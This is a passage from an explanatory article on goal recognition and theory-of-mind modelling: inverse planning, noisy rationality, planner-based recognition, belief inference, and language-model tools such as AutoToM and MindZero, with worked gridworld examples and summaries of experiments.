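The main objection to counting is that more data never removes the ambiguity caused by a hidden goal. After a million journeys through the crossing, a count by cell still gives each direction at the centre a probability of a quarter, and the loss is still 2 bits. The extra data only makes the estimate of the average policy more precise.

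Longer contexts recover some of the missing information, as the last move does in the arms of the crossing, but they cannot show which way the agent will turn at the centre.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a longer context would help. Rosman notes that if agents do many different things in the same context, this may be because they have different goals or because the description leaves out something the observer could have seen. One way to find out is to add detail and check whether the counts become more concentrated, but this requires enough data to fill the larger table.

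More data about the same agent can help predict its turn at the centre if its goal stays the same. Suppose the observer keeps a separate table for each agent and has watched one agent go from the west end to the north end. The next time that agent reaches the centre, the counts in its table give north a probability of 97% with α = 0.01, but only 40% with α = 1. The smaller α is better here because an agent with a fixed goal always makes the same turn.

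From that one journey, the observer cannot predict what the agent would do in cells it did not cross, because those rows of the observer's table are still empty. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* notes more generally that it is hard to extend observed actions to new situations without knowing the agent's preferences. An observer who had worked out that the agent wanted the north end could predict its moves from any cell on the map.

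## Inferring the goal and predicting the route to it

Inverse planning assumes that goals cause actions, because an agent plans steps to achieve its goal. An observer can work backward, asking which goals would make the observed steps sensible, and then plan forward from the likelier goals to predict what the agent will do next. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare this backward inference to vision, which researchers often call "inverse graphics" because the viewer has to recover a scene from an image of it.

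The main argument for the approach is that goals carry over to new situations. If somebody moves a wall, an observer who knows the agent's goal can plan a new route around the wall and expect the agent to take it.

Even infants seem to infer an agent's goal and predict its route. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, describes an experiment by Gergely, Csibra and colleagues, who showed infants a circle jumping over an obstacle to reach another object. When the experimenters moved the obstacle out of the way, the infants looked longer at the circle if it kept to its curved path than if it went straight, which suggests that the curved path surprised them. Infants who had seen the same jumps with no obstacle to explain them looked equally long at both paths.

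### From goals to the next move

The observer lists the possible goals and gives each a prior probability P(g). For each goal, the observer then works out how good every action would be in every state. The usual measure is the *action value* Q_g(s, a), which is minus the cost of taking action a and then completing the journey to g. If each step in the crossing costs 1 and an agent at the centre wants to reach the east end, a step east has an action value of −3. Any other step has a value of −5, because the agent would have to come back.

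If the observer assumed that agents always take the best action, a single wrong turn would rule out the true goal. *Noisy rationality* is the assumption that better actions are more likely but mistakes are possible. The standard formula, known as softmax or Boltzmann choice, is

π(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q_g(s, a′))

The parameter β sets how reliable the agent is. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. When β is about 1.42, an agent at the centre of the crossing takes the correct exit with probability 0.85 and each of the other three with probability 0.05.

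The observer then multiplies each goal's prior by the probability of every observed action under that goal:

P(g | h) ∝ P(g) × Π_t π(a_t | s_t, g)

Here h is the history, Π_t is a product over the observed moves, and ∝ means that the observer rescales the results to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and P(g | h) is the *goal posterior*. To predict the next action, the observer averages the policies for the different goals, weighted by the posterior:

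P(a | s, h) = Σ_g P(g | h) × π(a | s, g)

The average policy has the same form, but its weights p(g | s) depend only on the current state.

### The crossing with noise

Suppose an agent enters the crossing from the south and is equally likely to be heading for any of the other three ends. Its moves up the south arm don't show which end it is heading for, because the routes to all three start that way. When the agent reaches the centre, the observer gives steps north, east and west a probability of 0.317 each, and a step back south 0.05. The agent then steps east.

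| Goal | Prior | Probability of a step east | Prior × probability | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North end | 0.333 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.053 |
| East end | 0.333 | 0.85 | 0.283 | 0.895 |
| West end | 0.333 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.053 |

Suppose agents in an arm move toward their goal 95% of the time (the softmax formula with the same β gives 94%). An agent that wants the east end will continue outward with probability 0.95, and one that took a wrong turn will do so with probability 0.05. The predicted probability of an outward move is therefore 0.895 × 0.95 + 0.105 × 0.05, or about 0.855. If the agent moves outward, the probability of the east goal rises to 0.994. If it turns back, that probability falls to 0.309.

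The agent's moves in this episode don't help predict its first move from the centre, but the observer can base its prior over goals on a count of where the agent finished in earlier episodes. If the agent finished at the north end on most days, the observer might give that goal a prior of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. The predicted probability of a step north from the centre is then 0.69.

If the agent steps east, the probability of the east goal rises from 0.1 to only 0.65, because the agent could still plausibly be heading north and have taken a wrong turn.

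### When the start and the current state are enough

Under the *maximum-entropy* model of noise, an observer expects the agent to keep its costs low while keeping its choices as varied as possible, with a parameter α setting how much variety counts. A small α means an efficient agent, so α plays the same role as 1/β. An observer who uses this model to infer the goal can ignore everything the agent did between its starting point and its current state. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) uses this result to design agents that mislead observers about their destination.

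The model gives each state a value for each goal:

V_g(s) = α ln Σ_a exp(Q_g(s, a) / α)

This is a softened version of the value of the best action, and it takes every route to the goal into account, with cheap routes counting most. Suppose that actions have certain outcomes and that later costs count as much as earlier ones. If action a has cost c(s, a) and leads to state s′, then

Q_g(s, a) = −c(s, a) + V_g(s′)

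and the policy is

π(a | s, g) = exp([Q_g(s, a) − V_g(s)] / α)

The logarithm of the probability of one move is therefore

ln π(a_t | s_t, g) = [−c(s_t, a_t) + V_g(s_{t+1}) − V_g(s_t)] / α

The probability of a path is the product of these probabilities, so its logarithm is their sum. When the observer adds up the values along the path from s_1 to s_T, almost everything cancels:

[V_g(s_2) − V_g(s_1)] + [V_g(s_3) − V_g(s_2)] + … + [V_g(s_T) − V_g(s_{T−1})] = V_g(s_T) − V_g(s_1)

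Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. The costs do not cancel in the same way, but their total is the same for every goal, so it disappears when the observer rescales the posterior. That leaves

P(g | h) ∝ P(g) × exp([V_g(s_T) − V_g(s_1)] / α)

(The formula printed by Savas and colleagues omits the division by α, which makes no difference when α is 1.)

A goal gains probability to the extent that the agent has moved closer to it since the start. If the agent wanders off and returns to its starting point, the observer's posterior returns to the prior. The only part of an episode's history that matters is therefore where the agent began. The observer can also compute every posterior in advance by calculating V_g once for each goal.

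Masters and Sardina found a similar result for agents travelling across a known map in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017). An observer who knows an agent's starting point and current location can rank its possible destinations without knowing the route it took between them. They give the example of airport security staff, who could work out in advance which locations would most strongly suggest that a person is heading for a particular gate.

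The cancellation depends on the exact form of the noise. Many models, including the one in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), use the softmax formula with the cost of the best remaining plan. The softmax denominator then contributes a factor at each state the agent visits, and this factor may not cancel because it can differ between goals.

Suppose an open grid has two equally likely goals, one far to the north and one far to the north-east. The best move toward the northern goal is north, while north and east are equally good moves toward the north-eastern one. With β at 1.42, a step north has probability 0.85 if the agent is heading for the northern goal and 0.47 if it is heading for the north-eastern one. A step south is a mistake in both cases, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.028 respectively. If the agent steps north and then back south, the probability of the northern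 goal rises from 50% to 76%, although the agent is back where it started. The maximum-entropy model would leave that probability at 50%.

Fixed error rates can also invalidate the result. In the noisy crossing, after an agent steps east and returns to the centre, the probability of the east goal is 0.309 instead of a third, because agents make fewer mistakes in the arms than at the centre. Random outcomes and discounting also disrupt the cancellation, so Savas and colleagues present their formula as an approximation that holds when both have little effect. It also fails if the agent can change its goal partway, because recent moves then matter more than early ones.

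### How people judge goals in a maze

Baker and colleagues tested whether people's judgments resemble inverse planning. They showed participants a dot moving through a simple maze and told them that it was an intelligent alien. They then compared the participants' judgments with four models, which differ in how they would explain someone who walks towards the lifts, stops and turns back:

- The *one-goal* model assumes a single fixed destination, so the walker must have made a mistake.
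- The *changing-goals* model allows the walker to have changed their mind.
- The *subgoal* model allows an errand on the way, such as posting a letter.
- The *motion-cue* model looks only at the latest move and assumes that the walker wants whatever they are now approaching.

The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the participants' average judgments, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers fitted each model's parameters to some of the data and tested the model on the rest.

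| Model | Goal judged during the action | Goal judged afterwards | Future route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Motion cues only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 animations of a dot moving toward one of three marked goals. Each animation paused before the dot reached a goal, and people rated how likely each goal was. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. If the dot went around the wall when it could have gone through the gap, people thought it was less likely to be heading for the goal just behind the wall. They still took this into account later, when the dot's latest moves fitted two goals equally well, and rated one goal nearly twice as likely as the other. The motion-cue model predicted about equal ratings for the two.

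But such cases were rare, so the motion-cue model fits almost as well overall as the changing-goals model. The experiment is good evidence that people use the earlier path when it matters, but in most of these animations the latest move was enough.

In the second experiment, another 16 people watched a longer stretch of the path and then judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier, marked point. Their answers differed from point to point along the same path. The one-goal and subgoal models did badly because they assume a constant final goal and so cannot reproduce this variation.

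The third experiment is the closest to action prediction. Its 23 participants saw one to four complete journeys to a single visible goal. They then predicted whether the dot would take a direct route from a new starting point or detour through a square where earlier journeys had changed direction. The more journeys they saw detour through the same square, the more they expected another detour. The one-goal model always predicted the direct route. Under the changing-goals model, each detour was a change of goal, so the model predicted more arbitrary changes in future.

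No single model fit people's judgments best in all three experiments, so an observer has to decide what kind of goal to look for as well as which goal it is. Baker and colleagues suggest that people infer both. In each experiment, the model that best matched people's judgments also gave the highest probability to the paths those people had seen.

These correlations are strong evidence about how people reason in simple mazes. They don't show how accurately inverse planning would predict real agents, because they measure how closely a model matches people, and the researchers drew the paths themselves.

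### Goal recognition with a planner

Working out action values for every state is feasible in a small maze but not in a world with billions of states. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, avoid it by using a classical planner, a program that searches for a cheap sequence of actions from a known start to a given goal. For each possible goal, they ask the planner for the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O in the right order, and for the cheapest plan that doesn't. The difference in cost determines how likely the observations are under that goal:

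Δ(g) = cost(g with O) − cost(g without O)

P(O | g) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ(g)))

A goal gets a high likelihood if reaching it by acting as the agent did takes less effort than the alternatives, or at least not much more. Bayes' rule then turns these likelihoods into a posterior distribution over goals.

Their main example is an 11×11 grid with six possible goals, where straight steps cost 1 and diagonal steps cost √2. The agent's path is not the shortest way to any of the goals. Their earlier method, in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, kept only goals with an optimal plan that matched the observations, so it would have rejected all six. The newer method ranks them. After six steps, Δ is 3.17 for goal A and 0.83 for goal C. With β = 1, the observations are about 7.5 times as likely under C as under A. By the eleventh step, the agent's actual goal, E, is clearly the most likely.

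Comparing the shortest plan that fits the observations with the shortest plan that conflicts with them also captures evidence that the length of the route would miss. Suppose an agent that can't move diagonally begins by going up, and three goals lie above it, one straight ahead and one to each side. Going up is on a shortest route to all three. But an agent heading for either side goal could have started sideways without lengthening its route, while an agent heading straight up could not, so the goal straight ahead becomes the most likely. Masters and Sardina's simpler formula compares the shortest plan that fits the observations with the shortest plan overall. This formula scores the three goals equally, but Masters and Sardina prove that the two formulas agree whenever the agent has strayed from the best route.

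The method doesn't account for a goal having several optimal plans. If a goal has four optimal plans and only one fits the observations, the formula gives the observations a probability of 1/2 when it should be 1/4. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) instead compares the observations with a distribution of paths to the goal.

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem. In one, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. When the observer saw half of the agent's actions, a planner that guarantees an optimal plan always ranked the true word first or tied for first, but took about 24 minutes per problem. A faster planner took 53 seconds and ranked the true word first or tied for first in 54% of problems. In an easier grid problem with about seven possible goals, both planners always singled out the right goal, and the faster planner took nine seconds.

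### Agents that plan badly

Noisy rationality treats a mistake as an occasional slip by an agent that knows the best action. People also make mistakes because they haven't thought far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent in a maze of locked doors, where each key works only once. The agent wants a blue gem, but it uses its first key on the nearest door and finds that it can no longer reach the gem. Ramírez and Geffner's method would reject the blue gem as the goal, because no plan that reaches the gem includes that mistake.

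Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model the planning itself. Their agent searches through a limited, randomly chosen number of states, follows the most promising partial plan, and then plans again. The observer keeps a collection of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. It extends a guess's plan only when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, and it gives more weight to guesses that match what the agent does.

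The researchers asked eight people to infer the agent's goal in ten journeys, six of which involved poor or failed plans. Their method's probabilities correlated with the people's average judgments at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for an observer model that assumed the agent was noisily rational. When an agent turned back to fetch a different key, people quickly changed their minds about its goal. The observer model updated more slowly because it assigned a fairly high probability to an agent undoing its own moves by accident.

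The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing half or three quarters of a journey. The comparison method assumed noisy rationality and computed its action values with a limited number of calculations.

| World | Limited planning, half | Noisy rationality, half | Limited planning, three quarters | Noisy rationality, three quarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi grid (125 states, 3 goals) | 56% | 42% | 67% | 92% |
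| Doors, keys and gems (about 100,000 states, 3 goals) | 74% | 33% | 74% | 33% |

In the larger world, the comparison method did no better than chance because its calculations never settled on usable action values. A version that had seen the test journeys in advance, and so could concentrate on the states they passed through, scored 60% at the halfway point and 80% at three quarters. Much of the difference therefore comes from how much computation the comparison method needs, not from a better account of how agents make mistakes. In the small taxi grid, ordinary noisy rationality was quicker and, by the later stage, much more accurate.

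Many of the test journeys came from the same kind of limited planner that the method assumes, which could have inflated its scores. But the method also did well on journeys by five people. In the doors maze, it ranked their true goal first 79% of the time after three quarters of the journey.

### The cost of considering every goal

Inverse planning can be slow because the observer has to solve the agent's problem once for every goal the agent might have. In the doors maze, the noisily rational observer spent 55 minutes on calculations before the first move. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method took about three seconds to start and less than a second for each later step. Masters and Sardina showed that on a known map with fixed destinations, the observer can do most of the computation in advance.

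These savings are harder to get when there are many possible goals. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated kitchen with more than 1,000 possible meals, made up of five starters, 30 main dishes and five desserts. Computing two plans for every meal would take over 2,000 calls to the planner. The team first looked for the five meals with the shortest plans that fitted the observations, then calculated probabilities only for those, which took at most ten calls.

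| Share of actions seen | True meal among the five | True meal ranked first | Ranked first by the earlier method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 22.3% | 10.5% | 6.0% |
| 40% | 72.9% | 44.0% | 32.6% |
| 60% | 99.8% | 75.5% | 80.9% |
| 80% | 100% | 80.3% | 91.5% |

The earlier method picks the meal with the shortest plan that fits the actions seen so far. Zhang and colleagues improved on it early in the meal, when a forecast is most useful, but did worse later. When only 20% of the actions had been seen, their shortcut left the true meal out of the final five in more than three quarters of cases, and no later calculation could put it back.

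### Where the list of goals comes from

Somebody usually has to write the list of possible goals by hand, and leaving out the true goal can be worse than having no theory. Suppose an observer of the noisy crossing doesn't know that agents go to the east end. When an agent from the south steps east, the observer concludes that it has taken a wrong turn on its way north or west, and gives another step outward only a 5% chance. If the agent takes that step, the observer loses 4.32 bits, compared with 0.23 for an observer whose list includes the east end. An observer who simply counted moves would correct the error after enough journeys, but this one will repeat it every time. The only warning sign is that the agent's behaviour is improbable under every goal on the list.

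Recent work has loosened this requirement in different ways. *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) presents a shared set of tests, including gridworlds, in which the observer first learns how the environment works and then receives a new set of goals. The accompanying library emphasises methods that learn from experience and don't need a hand-written description of every action. Four of the library's six methods can adapt to new goals in practice, though someone still has to supply the goals.

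*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a language model the observed actions and a list of candidate goals, and has it judge how well each goal fits. In one example, the agent put block A on block S and then block C on block A, and the model chose the goal that included both placements. This method can replace the planner, but it still needs a list of candidate goals.

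*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) does away with the fixed list of goals. It represents goals as short computer programs, which can specify subgoals, the order of steps and physical constraints. The system proposes programs that might explain a demonstration and uses a planner to test how well each one fits the agent's actions.

When the set of possible goals is open-ended, a complicated enough goal can fit any path, as Baker and colleagues point out, because the observer can add a subgoal wherever the agent turned. If someone strays slightly on the way home, the observer could suppose they wanted to visit the exact spot they strayed to. The observer therefore needs a prior that favours simple goals, so that a subgoal becomes likely only if it explains a large detour, or the same detour on several occasions. Somebody has to choose how strongly to favour simple goals or learn it from other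 agents, much as with α in a count.

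## Inferring what the agent believes

An observer who knows an agent's goal can still predict the wrong move if the agent is mistaken about where things are. Suppose the crossing has a tea machine at the west end, and last night somebody moved the coffee machine from the east end to the west end. An agent that comes in from the south wanting coffee, but hasn't heard about the move, turns east at the centre, away from the coffee.

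An observer who plans from the true state wrongly expects the agent to turn west. Suppose that the north arm is closed, that agents never go back down the south arm, and that an agent sees a machine only when it reaches the machine's cell. Suppose also that on each move from the centre onward, the agent steps toward where it thinks its drink is with probability 0.95 and the opposite way with probability 0.05. The observer then assigns probability 0.05 to each of the three steps to the east end. Each step has a surprisal of 4.32 bits, for a total of 13 bits, although the observer was right about both the goal and the map.

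Goal inference doesn't help here because both drinks are actually in the west. Steps east look like mistakes whichever drink the agent wants, so they don't change the posterior over goals.

The observer must track the *agent's belief*, which is what the agent takes to be true of the world. This is different from the goal posterior, which describes the observer's uncertainty about the agent's goal. For example, the agent may be wrongly certain that the coffee is in the east, while the observer is only fairly sure that the agent wants coffee.

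### Seeing, updating and acting

The usual model is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, which is an MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state. The agent goes through three steps before each move:

1. It gets an observation o, which depends on where it is standing and what blocks its view.
2. It uses the observation to update its belief from b₀ to b₁.
3. It chooses an action a that serves its goal g, given what it now believes.

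The observer works backward from the action. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, give the posterior for a single move, which in the notation used so far is

P(b₀, b₁, o, g, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, g) × P(b₁ | o, b₀) × P(o | s) × P(b₀, g, s)

The last factor, P(b₀, g, s), is the prior over the agent's initial belief b₀, its goal g and the state of the world s. The state includes things the observer may not be able to see. If the observer can see everything, s is known and only b₀ and g are uncertain.

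P(o | s) is the probability that the agent sees o in state s. In a gridworld, the observer can find this by tracing the agent's lines of sight and checking which cells the walls hide.

P(b₁ | o, b₀) describes how the agent changes its mind. The agent's belief is itself a set of probabilities, one for each way the world might be. If y is one of these possible worlds, a rational agent updates by Bayes' rule:

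b₁(y) ∝ P(o | y) × b₀(y)

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the coffee machine is in the east and a 10% chance that it is in the west. If the agent reaches the east end and finds no machine, it becomes certain that the machine is in the west. If it overlooks a machine one time in ten, it becomes only 53% sure that the machine is in the west. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) allows for such oversights.

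The first factor, P(a | b₁, g), is the policy. It can use the same softmax formula as ordinary inverse planning, but the observer calculates the action values from the agent's beliefs instead of the true state.

For a longer journey, the observer repeats the calculation for each move, using the updated belief from one move as the starting belief for the next. Later moves can also change the observer's view of what the agent believed earlier. If somebody walks round a building, stops and comes straight back, their return suggests they had expected to find something else there.

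### One detour, two conclusions

Suppose the observer of the coffee machine starts with no idea which drink the agent wants or where it thinks the coffee is, so each of the four combinations has a prior of 0.25. The agent reaches the centre and steps east.

| Goal | Where the agent thinks the coffee is | Prior | Probability of a step east | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coffee | East end | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.864 |
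| Coffee | West end | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Tea | East end | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Tea | West end | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

The probability that the agent wants coffee rises from 0.5 to 0.909, and so does the probability that it thinks the coffee is in the east. Neither the desire nor the belief explains the step east on its own, because an agent that wants tea has no reason to go east wherever it thinks the coffee is, and an agent that wants coffee goes east only if it wrongly thinks the coffee is there.

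The observer now gives another step east a probability of 0.83, and its total log loss for the walk to the east end is 2.2 bits instead of 13. Considering false beliefs would have made its predictions worse if the agent had gone straight to the west end, with a log loss of 0.64 bits, compared with 0.22 for the observer who assumed that the agent knew the way.

The agent finds no coffee at the east end. It knows the coffee machine is at one end or the other, so it must now believe the machine is at the west end, and the observer can predict that it will walk back. An observer who inferred the agent's earlier belief but forgot to update it would expect the agent to turn round again after one step and return to the east end.

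### The food-truck experiments

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason in this way about a hungry student looking for lunch. Their gridworld was a campus with two parking spots in opposite corners and a building that blocked the view between them. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) might use the two spots, so at least one truck was always missing.

In one scenario, the student leaves the office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot. The student walks past it and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that the student liked Mexican food best and had wrongly expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. The Mexican truck never appears in the animation, so a method that inferred goals only from the object the student was approaching could not have reached this conclusion.

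Sixteen people watched 78 such animations. They rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had believed about the far spot before setting off. The researchers analysed 73 of the scenarios and left out five in which no belief or preference would have made the route sensible.

In the second experiment, 176 people had to work out from the agent's movements which of three food carts stood in the north, west and east. They knew that the agent preferred cart A to B and B to C, and that A and B might be closed. They saw 19 paths and rated how likely each of the six possible arrangements was. In one path, the agent looked at the north cart, then the west one, and returned to the north. People concluded that B was in the north and A in the west. This makes sense only if A was closed, since the agent would otherwise have stayed there. The agent didn't look in the east because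 it had already found B, the best cart still open.

The researchers compared people's average ratings with the full model and three rivals:

- The *true-belief* model assumes that the agent knows where everything is.
- The *no-cost* model includes beliefs but assumes that walking takes no effort.
- The *motion-cue* model has no theory of the agent's mind. It converts movement toward each spot directly into ratings, using weights fitted to people's answers.

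The table gives the correlations, with each model's parameters fitted on some scenarios and tested on others.

| Model | What the agent likes | What the agent believed | Where the carts are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| True belief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| No cost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The no-cost model infers beliefs poorly because a detour is evidence of what the student believes only if it takes effort. If walking took no effort, the student might as well look behind the building whatever they expected to find there.

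The motion-cue model matched people's belief ratings about as well as the full model did, so those ratings alone are weak evidence that people reason about minds. The evidence for the full model comes from the other two columns, where it did better even though the motion-cue model had the advantage of 48 fitted weights in the second experiment.

The first experiment is also less informative than it looks, because its 73 scenarios fall into seven types and people's ratings of what the student liked hardly varied within a type. Once the researchers controlled for type, the full model's predictions of these ratings barely correlated with people's answers (0.07). The 0.91 is therefore closer to a result from seven tests than from 73. Belief ratings varied more within types, and the model captured a little of that variation.

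*Bayesian Theory of Mind* describes what appears to be the same first experiment but compares the full model with a different set of alternative models. In one of these, the agent's beliefs never change, as in the example of the observer who expected the coffee-drinker to turn round again. Its correlations were 0.61 for likes and 0.39 for beliefs, compared with 0.90 and 0.76 for the full model. This analysis excluded animations that stopped midway because many participants had found them confusing.

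Like the earlier maze experiments, these are good evidence of how people judge others, in this case that they consider beliefs and goals together. They are not good evidence of how well anyone predicts an agent's next move.

### Why beliefs are harder to infer

Different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same action. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum give the example of Harold, who walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book so badly that he went anyway. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may have known the library was closed and come to use the drop box.

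A change to the coffee example shows the trade-off exactly. Suppose that if the coffee machine isn't at the east end, somebody has taken it away altogether. The agent at the centre thinks that it is there with probability p, and would walk d extra steps to have coffee instead of tea. If the coffee is there, going east gains the agent d, because both ends are three steps away. If it isn't, the agent has to come back for tea and wastes six steps. Going east is therefore worthwhile when

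p × d > 6 × (1 − p)

An agent that would walk only two extra steps for coffee needs to be more than 75% sure the coffee is there before it turns east, while one that would walk 54 extra steps needs to be only 10% sure. When the agent turns east, the observer learns that some such combination of desire and belief is likely, but not which one.

Beliefs are also harder to see than goals. A thirsty person's hand moves toward the glass, as Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum point out, but no movement shows as directly what the person thinks is in it. They cite evidence that infants can infer goals at five months, but that children don't reason reliably about false beliefs until about age four.

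Computation also grows, because the observer has to consider every belief with every goal. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* allowed seven values for each of three trucks, which makes 343 sets of preferences. The far parking spot could hold the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. If the observer divides the agent's confidence among these possibilities in steps of one sixth, there are 28 possible beliefs and 9,604 combinations of beliefs and preferences. A kitchen with ten cupboards, any of which might hold a plate, has 1,024 possible arrangements, not counting how confident the agent is in each.

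Planning is also harder, because an agent that is unsure of something has to decide whether going to look is worth the effort. Exact POMDP planning is infeasible in general, although Baker and colleagues note that approximate methods can handle millions of states.

Estimating each belief separately can save computation. Ten yes-or-no beliefs need ten probabilities, instead of one for each of the 1,024 possible combinations. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) estimates beliefs this way with a language model that takes in what the agent could observe and what it did. The model learns without labels for the agent's beliefs.

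However, treating linked unknowns as independent can lose information. If the agent in the original coffee example steps west, the probability that it wants coffee falls to 34%, and so does the probability that it thinks the coffee is in the east. Multiplying the two gives a 12% chance that both are true. The correct figure is under 2%, because an agent that wanted coffee and thought it was in the east would almost certainly have gone east.

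### Using a language model to propose hypotheses

In the food-truck experiments, the researchers decided in advance which beliefs and preferences were possible. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for this. The system first picks out the states and actions from a description of what happened. The language model then suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable, such as "Mark thinks the salmon is in the microwave", and the system discards the implausible ones. The language model also estimates each factor in the posterior, such as how likely Mark would be to open the microwave if he believed the salmon was there, and the system combines the estimates using Bayes' rule.

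AutoToM also chooses which hidden variables to include. It gives each candidate model a score,

U = −H − 0.02 × (number of hidden variables)

where H is the entropy of the answer, here in natural units. The penalty favours simple models. AutoToM adds goals, beliefs or observations while doing so improves the score, and if the score stays below −0.693 it brings in an earlier moment of the story. That threshold is the score of a coin toss between two answers, before any penalty.

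One test question asks whether Kavya, who is arranging a bouquet, believes that her roses are fresh. With two hidden variables, AutoToM gave "yes" a probability of 0.50, for a score of −0.733. After it added her goal of making a beautiful bouquet, the probability rose to 0.97 and the score to −0.195, so it stopped adding variables.

The score depends on confidence rather than accuracy, so a model that leaves out an important variable can pass if it gives a wrong answer with enough confidence. Zhang, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that AutoToM sometimes fails to identify a relevant variable.

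On five sets of questions about stories and videos, AutoToM using the language model GPT-4o averaged 82% correct, compared with 63% for GPT-4o alone and 74% for the best reasoning model tested.

They also gave it written descriptions of seven food-truck scenarios, one of each type, and compared its answers with the original participants' ratings.

| Judgment | AutoToM | GPT-4o | o3-mini-high | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
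| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal, when the agent can see everything | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| What the agent likes (food trucks) | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| What the agent believed (food trucks) | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.60 |

The first row comes from Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's 2009 maze experiment, where the agent has no false beliefs to infer. On it, two of the language models matched people slightly better than AutoToM did. AutoToM's advantage appears only when the agent's view is limited, which suggests that the explicit calculation helps when belief and goal interact. But there are only seven scenarios, and all of these language models date from 2025 or earlier.

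### Training without labels

AutoToM is slow because it calls a language model many times for each question. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead train a small language model to answer in one call. The training data doesn't need labels for what the people in it were thinking.

During training, the model sees a sequence of actions and proposes several hypotheses about the agent's mind, m₁ to m_N, with probabilities q₁ to q_N. A planner or a larger language model then estimates how likely the observed actions would be under each hypothesis. The reward is

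R = Σ qᵢ × ln[P(actions | mᵢ) × P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ × ln qᵢ

The first sum is high when the model gives high probability to hypotheses that are plausible in advance and make the actions likely. The second part is the entropy of the model's answer, which raises the reward when the model spreads probability across several hypotheses. For a given list of hypotheses, the reward is highest when the probabilities follow Bayes' rule.

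For the step east in the coffee example, a model that listed all four combinations and put all its probability on the best one would score −1.44. Giving each combination a probability of 0.25 would score −2.26. The posterior in the table scores −1.29, the maximum.

The reward depends on the planner that scores the actions, so if the planner misrepresents how people behave, the model would learn the same mistake. The prior P(mᵢ) also matters because, without it, a model can make almost any action look likely by proposing that the person wants to move every object in the house.

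Zhang, Lu and colleagues first tested MindZero in a 10×10 gridworld where a simulated person brings two coloured objects together. A small model trained with MindZero picked the person's intention from two options correctly 95% of the time, up from 38% before training. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the large models, scored 84%. The simulated person can see everything, so the test covers goals but not false beliefs.

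They also used it to guide a helper in a simulated home. Twelve volunteers finished their tasks 20% faster with MindZero's help than alone, and 23% faster with help from the much larger Gemini 3 Flash. The difference between the two models could easily be due to chance. The untrained version of the same small model made the volunteers only 3% faster. Here too, the helper had to infer what people were trying to do, not what they believed.

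A separate set of 600 questions involves the beliefs of someone searching a home for an object. For example, if the person walks into the kitchen looking for a bowl, do they think there is one there? The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50%.

| Language model | Alone | With AutoToM | With MindZero training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 34.8% | 51.0% | 77.8% |
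| Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | 54.5% | 67.5% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.2% | 80.2% | Not tested |

The trained Llama model came close to AutoToM's best result. It used about a fifth of the computation that AutoToM used with the same model, and roughly a ninetieth of what AutoToM used with the large Qwen model.

Some of this gain probably comes from training on similar questions. The researchers built 4,866 training examples from the question set's training episodes, in the same two-option format as the test, while the other methods had no such training. The scores also combine questions about beliefs with questions about goals, so the improvement on beliefs alone could be larger or smaller.

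## Learning to predict from many agents' histories

In inverse planning, researchers must choose the planner, the amount of noise and usually the possible goals. An observer could instead watch many agents and learn which features of their histories help predict what they do next.

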